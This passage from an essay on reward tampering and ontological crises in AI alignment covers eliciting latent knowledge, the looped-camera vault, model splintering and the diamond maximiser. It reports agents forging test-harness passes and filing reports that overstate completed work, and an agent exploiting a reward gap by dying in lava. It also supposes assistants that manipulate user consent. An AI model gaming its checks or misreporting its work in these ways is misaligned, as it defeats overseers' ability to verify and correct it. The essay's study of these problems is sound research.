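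Every fix depends on somebody having thought of a route to the reward, though some block far more than the attack that prompted them. Denying the agent's code permission to read the file of expected outputs stops every program that would open it, including ones nobody has imagined, whereas a search for copied code catches only the kinds of copying it was built to detect. A policy that obtained the answers without reading the file would defeat both.

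The benchmark also shows that an evaluator would learn little from the agents' own accounts. Zeng and colleagues classified a sample of 2,157 final reports. When an agent declared a step complete and mentioned no shortcomings, the step still failed verification 57% of the time, compared with 65% for all steps. Developers learned far more from running the rebuilt program than from the reports, and running it required no new concepts and no access to the model's activity. For tricks that engineers can name, this supports both the information view and the tampering view's advice to keep the instrument out of the policy's reach.

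### Value functions that learn what pays

Reinforcement learning produces some evaluators, such as value functions, which estimate how much reward a policy will collect from a given state onwards. Many training methods use a network called a critic as the value function, and strengthen actions that turn out better than the critic predicted. If a critic modelled the world well enough, it might seem a good candidate for detecting tampering.

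*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) studies a critic trained for 10 billion steps in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent earns 1 point the first time it reaches each of 22 achievements, and gains or loses 0.1 when its health changes. One chain of achievements ends with collecting a diamond, which requires an iron pickaxe. The researchers changed one or two details of a game state, kept everything else fixed and recorded how the critic's estimate changed.

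The critic's estimate was higher with both a diamond and an iron pickaxe present than with either alone or neither in 95.6% of 3,483 states. This evidence is stronger because extra items usually lower the estimate, as the critic treats a full inventory as a sign that most of the rewards are gone. The critic also valued ripe plants above unripe ones in 99.3% of cases and usually valued nearby water most when the agent was thirsty and in poor health.

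Naderi and colleagues conclude that the critic has formed an implicit world model. Their tests show that its estimates respond to the game's rules. They didn't examine the critic's internal activity, which the stricter standard of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg requires, but their evidence is enough to justify asking what a critic does with such knowledge.

In this case, it helped the agent find a gap in the reward. In 69% of games, the agent ended its life by walking into lava. It lost points for losing health but not for dying in lava, so once few rewards remained, dying at once could score better than staying alive. When the researchers added a 2-point penalty for death, the agent stopped doing this and got better at the two hardest achievements. The agent had not tampered with anything, since the game calculated the reward as the designers wrote it. The critic had learned that same reward,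 including its lack of a penalty for death.

The study did not test tampering, but the critic's training target shows what to expect. Let G be the total reward that the policy observes from state s onwards. Training reduces the average of (V(s) − G)², which is smallest when V(s) equals the expected value of G in that state. This formula does not include what the developers want. A better model of the world brings V(s) closer to the expected observed reward, so if tampering raises that reward, a better critic will predict higher reward in states that lead to tampering.

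If the repair agent forges its passes on 10% of bugs, and honest repair earns 0.608 on average while forgery earns 0.95, a critic with no information about the agent's choice predicts about 0.642. If the critic can't represent a change to the harness, its prediction stays there until the result arrives, and training then strengthens the forgery because it earned more than predicted. A critic that does represent the change raises its prediction to 0.95 as soon as the agent edits the harness, so training can credit that particular edit. The richer model makes the tampering easier to learn, even though forging a pass still fixes no bugs.

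Such a critic would represent the distinction that the evaluator lacks, and developers might be able to extract it. They could give the critic two states that differ only in whether someone has altered the harness, and check whether its estimate is higher for the altered one. Naderi and colleagues recommend this kind of probing to find unsafe shortcuts before they affect behaviour. In Crafter, though, the researchers knew every rule and could choose which details to change. To use the method on a harness, developers would first have to think of the alteration.

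## Whether this is the sharpest ontological crisis in deep learning

Developers can guard a test harness or probe a critic without deciding whether the gap between evaluator and policy is an ontological crisis, but the answer affects what they can expect from a solution. If tampering is a clear case of such a crisis, a method that exposes looped camera footage should also help when an AI adopts a new model in which its goal no longer makes sense. If tampering is a different problem, success with cameras would be little evidence that the method helps with such goals.

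Calling this the sharpest ontological crisis requires comparing it with others. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a thesis from the University of Tartu, argues that researchers have treated a wide range of problems as one, even though the problems differ in difficulty and need different methods. Some arise when a model's level of detail changes, and others when the physical or social context changes.

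Four tests help to compare them:

- **Loss of meaning.** When everyone knows the facts, does the old goal still fail to say which outcomes are better?
- **Silence.** Do the score and the observations go on looking normal?
- **Training pressure.** Does ordinary training make the failure more likely?
- **Evidence.** Have experiments produced the failure in trained networks?

Loss of meaning is part of what de Blanc meant by a crisis. The other tests measure how much trouble a failure would cause, so a failure could be silent, common and well documented without being a crisis.

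### A concept that splits

People have used the word "honour" for reputation, chastity, personal integrity and the right to go first. Where people who had one of these usually had the others, an instruction to increase people's honour would have seemed clear. Once people often have one without the others, the old usage doesn't settle which to increase. Some AI safety researchers call this model splintering, when a concept that works in one model stops working in a more detailed one.

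Let R be a reward defined on the old model. For each state s of the new model that the old model could also describe, let q(s) be its old description. A new reward R\* preserves the old goal if R\*(s) = R(q(s)) for all those states. The reward has splintered if several natural choices of R\* meet this condition but assign different values to other states.

The SmartVault's camera can splinter a reward in this way. Let p be 1 if the diamond is in the room and 0 otherwise, and let d be 1 if the camera shows it and 0 otherwise. In every training case p = d, so the reward wp + (1 − w)d fits the data equally well for any w between 0 and 1. If the diamond is gone but the camera plays a loop that still shows it, then p = 0 and d = 1, and the reward is 1 − w, which the training data don't determine. A learner that kept all these rewards as candidates could notice that they disagree, and ask its developers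 or act cautiously.

The owner doesn't share the learner's uncertainty. She wants w = 1 and would say so if asked, whereas people who value honour may have no answer ready. Christiano and colleagues call model splintering "in some sense the 'other half'" of ontology identification, because it assumes a partial translation that would already be enough to expose a tampered camera.

*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) describes two concepts that could each split into two meanings as people deploy AI. Developers might train a system to be transparent, meaning that it explains its reasoning clearly. If the system later produces clear, convincing explanations that don't reflect how it reached its answers, "transparent" could mean either clear or faithful. Consent could split in a similar way if an assistant builds such rapport with users that they approve actions they would otherwise have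 refused. Training may encourage this, since trusting users are easier to assist.

Spizzirri distinguishes changes in a concept's meaning from distributional shift, a statistical change in a system's inputs that developers can in principle detect and correct by retraining. Retraining on new preferences supposedly doesn't help when a concept's meaning changes, because people express those preferences in the old vocabulary.

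The distinction is useful, but these examples support it less well than honour does. People knew long before AI that a fluent explanation can be false and that a trusted friend can talk someone into a bad decision. A rater who sees only the explanation lacks a fact about the system, so the transparency case is close to the observation gap. Once somebody points out the difference, raters can use it in their judgements, which makes retraining more promising than Spizzirri allows. Both cases are also hypothetical. Spizzirri cites findings that models with agentic capabilities pursue misaligned objectives far more often than they do in supervised evaluations, but those findings concern behaviour and don't show that a concept's meaning has changed.

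### An AI whose concepts have no counterpart for what people value

An AI's model might contain nothing that plainly corresponds to what people care about. Christiano and colleagues first consider examples from physics, where people might think in terms of solid objects while the AI thinks in terms of atoms, or people might use today's particle physics while the AI uses vibrating strings. They find this picture useful but don't think such a mismatch is very likely. If it did happen, they expect the translation would be relatively easy to find, and they think scientists might do well at tracing how the new structures give rise to the old ones.

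The second example is an alien social theory. An AI might make long-term predictions from principles about how ideas spread through societies, without ever referring to what any individual believes or wants. Its model would have no variable for a particular person's wishes. The principles would still imply predictions about individuals, including what they would say, but a reporter trained on such a model might learn to predict people's statements instead of working out what is true of them.

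Christiano and colleagues are "by far most worried" about messy mismatches, in which people couldn't describe the AI's picture of the world as more or less detailed than their own, or perhaps as made of abstractions at all. The AI's beliefs about the world might be inseparable from its rules of thumb for thinking, or it might reason from a tangle of correlations that has no hierarchy but captures real regularities. They based this on their impression of the language models of 2021.

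Roger and colleagues' probe was nearly perfect on the stories about an AI's profits, which suggests that models represent at least some everyday facts in a readable form. But the models were small, so this result doesn't rule out messy mismatches in larger systems.

A goal can keep its meaning even when the model is messy. If the model implies that a certain person is unhappy, her happiness still has a definite value, even if it is hard to calculate. The goal loses its meaning only if it has no correct translation into the model's terms, or if several translations fit equally well.

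### The diamond maximiser

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* imagines an AI whose goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Its designers know about atoms but not nuclei. The AI's model represents each atom as a token with an element number (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The goal is to maximise the number of 6s whose list contains exactly four other 6s.

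Then the AI sees experimental results that reveal nuclear physics. If it can consider only universes built from its original tokens, the simplest remaining explanation is an enormous computer made of classical atoms that simulates nuclear and quantum physics and controls what the AI's webcam shows. The AI would then try to make diamonds in the universe outside this computer, and it isn't obvious what that would lead it to do. Arbital notes that an agent that assigns zero probability to quark-based universes behaves exactly like one that believes in them but values everything in them equally.

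If the AI can adopt the new physics, it has to redefine carbon, presumably as any atom whose nucleus has six protons. Arbital calls this utility rebinding and says nobody has a candidate formula for it. De Blanc's map is arguably a candidate, though a poor one because of how it handles the looped camera.

The AI must also decide whether carbon-14 counts toward its goal. Carbon-14 makes the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. The old goal never distinguished the two, so it can't settle the question. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. People might agree about every region of its brain and every ability it has, and still disagree about how much to care about it. Asking the programmers may not help an AI that is reinterpreting all its concepts, because it may no longer know what in its new model counts as a programmer.

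This is a clear loss of meaning, but the diamond maximiser isn't a deep learning system. It has unlimited computing power and a hand-written goal. Arbital predicts that a realistic agent will run into the problem long before it discovers new physics, because it is likely to find a more efficient way to represent diamonds first.

Any further training can change how a neural network represents things, which is a problem for belief-based rewards like those of Everitt and colleagues. If the SmartVault's owner rewarded a pattern in the predictor's activity, she could probably catch such a change by retesting the pattern on cases she understands.

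### A fixed reward model that meets unfamiliar inputs

Suppose a robot is looking for a lost cat, and a reward model scores its photographs. All the training pictures showed black cats or white dogs, so the reward model may have learned to reward dark fur. If so, it would give full marks to a picture of a black dog and none to a picture of a white cat.

This is ordinary distributional shift. No hidden mechanism is involved, and the words "cat" and "dog" keep their usual meanings. The score doesn't reveal the mistake, but anyone can see it by looking at the photograph, whereas looking at the picture doesn't help when the camera is looped. Training can still make the mistake more common, because a robot rewarded for photographing black dogs will photograph more of them, whether or not it models the evaluator.

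### The comparison

| Case | Loss of meaning | Silence | Training pressure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation gap | No, the score stays defined and people know what they wanted | Yes, the observations look right too | Yes, when the exploit raises reward | Strong for exploits, mixed on whether policies model the mechanism |
| Concept that splits | Yes, if people can't say which part they value | Often, until somebody notices the difference | Sometimes, as when trusting users are easier to assist | Historical cases among people, hypothetical ones for AI |
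| AI with alien concepts | Only if no single translation is correct | Probably, if a reporter imitates people | Unclear | Little either way |
| Diamond maximiser | Yes | Unclear, since its behaviour is hard to predict | No, a discovery causes it | None, it is a thought experiment |
| Reward model with unfamiliar inputs | No | Partly, since the score looks normal but the input reveals the error | Yes, when the errors favour the policy | Strong, especially in image recognition |

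The observation gap has the strongest case when we consider silence, training pressure and evidence together. Researchers have seen trained models exploit their tests, but nobody has built a diamond maximiser. The gap is a strong candidate for the sharpest crisis if "sharpest" means the most pressing problem that a mismatch between two models of the world can cause in current systems.

It does badly on loss of meaning, because the score stays defined whatever the policy learns. Someone could reply that the crisis is in the designers' intended goal instead. They define that goal in their own model, but the policy's model predicts what each action will do. Until someone connects the two models, the intended goal assigns no value to the states that the policy distinguishes. If we treat the designers and the policy as one system, it has a goal in one ontology and predictions in another, as the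 diamond maximiser does.

This is a fair description of the structure, but it doesn't establish a loss of meaning. The designers' goal for the vault had a meaning all along, even though it had no translation. If somebody supplied the missing connection and told the designers everything, they would have nothing left to decide in the looped-camera case, because the diamond is gone and they wanted to keep it. In the carbon-14 case, they would still have to decide even after learning all the facts.

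Other kinds of deception come closer to an ontological crisis. Christiano and colleagues list ways people could look safe and happy on camera without being so. The pictures might not come from the camera, or the camera might be pointing at a moving picture. The figures on camera might be automata, actors, or the original people with tiny computers controlling some of their neurons. Most people know what to think about a moving picture, but they may have no settled view about someone whose brain is partly controlled by a machine. An observation gap can therefore become an ontological crisis if the policy changes the things people value in ways their concepts don't cover.

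### Whether a general method would prove too much

A forum argument about eliciting latent knowledge tries to show that no automatic method for matching ontologies could be both safe and useful. It goes as follows:

1. Take a yes-or-no question, such as whether the diamond is in the vault, and a set of easy cases that people can answer without error.
2. Assume a method that uses such a set to produce a reporter with two guarantees. The reporter never says "yes" when the true answer is "no", and it says "yes" to at least one case outside the set.
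3. Add the new cases to the easy set, since their answers must be right, and apply the method again with a new predictor.
4. If a suitable predictor always exists, the process can stop only when the set includes every case.

A limited number of easy factual answers would then be enough to extend a human concept to any situation, including those in which people would want to revise the concept. How they revise it depends on their purposes. For example, the organisers of a paragliding event distinguished licensed pilots from unlicensed ones. Then a very experienced pilot arrived from abroad without a local licence. The organisers could have classified the visitor in several sensible ways, and chose one that suited their goals.

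The easy answers contain no information about such goals, so the argument's proponents ask where the method could have got it. They say the puzzle remains even if the method stops before it reaches strange cases, because the method would have to identify which cases would make people revise their concepts. They suspect that the two guarantees can't both be met, but they have no formal proof.

One of several weaknesses readers found is that progress at every step doesn't guarantee that the process covers everything. Suppose the question is whether an essay is about astrology, and each new reporter can ignore one more blank space at the end of the text. Each reporter answers cases the previous one couldn't, but none is better at recognising astrology. The proponents accepted that they might need a stronger guarantee, such as solving a fixed share of the remaining cases in each round. If that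 share were 10%, fewer than 1% of the cases would remain after 44 rounds.

Realistic guarantees would also allow some errors. If each round had an independent 99% chance of adding no false answers, the chance of adding none in 100 rounds would be about 37%. The proponents suggested combining reporters that use different sensors, but these might all make the same mistake. Others objected that repeating the process can't create information that the first answers lacked. The proponents agreed, but replied that repetition might only draw out what those answers already implied, and nobody knows how much that is.

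A more serious objection is that the argument begins with cases that have an objective answer, but its surprising conclusion is about cases where people must decide what their words should mean. If the process covers only cases with an objective answer, it can finish without learning anyone's values. A reporter could leave ambiguous cases unresolved, and a search for plans that get a clear "yes" would avoid them.

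The proponents answered with a thought experiment about a pet dog. Suppose a surgical robot finds a plan that turns the dog's body into its mirror image. Every organ works, but the dog starves because its body can't use any food on Earth. A diamond could undergo the same change without losing anything its owner cares about. A reporter would therefore have to account for what people value in dogs and in diamonds to distinguish the acceptable change from the unacceptable one. But asking "will the dog be able to eat?" would expose the plan without requiring any new concept, so the difficulty is that the owner might not think to ask.

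When a camera has been tampered with, its owner already knows what to ask. A reporter has to extend "the camera shows the room" only to cases where the answer is clear but people can't see it. The forum argument gives no reason to think this is impossible, though it gives reason not to expect the same reporter to settle what counts as a person. Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that clear cases are enough for safety, because if it has become ambiguous whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong.

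Questions about causes can be clear even when questions about identity are not. Suppose someone replaces a chair, one tiny piece at a time, between 7:05 and 7:06. People may disagree about whether it is the same chair, but the claim that it looks the same because nothing has happened to it is clearly false. Likewise, the vault's owner can ask why the picture looks normal without first deciding what would count as the same diamond.

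This works even if the vault's owner can't understand the technology, as long as she has an ordinary explanation for it to contradict. In another of Christiano and colleagues' examples, Bob picks the number 7 at random, but tiny machines in his brain have influenced the choice without anyone knowing. They would accept "chance" as the explanation, because people have no more detailed account of why someone picks 7. But if such machines have replaced the part of his brain that remembers capitals, and they make him say that the capital of France is Paris, it is wrong to explain his answer by what he learned at school. The vault's owner also has an ordinary explanation: the camera shows a diamond because there is one in front of it.
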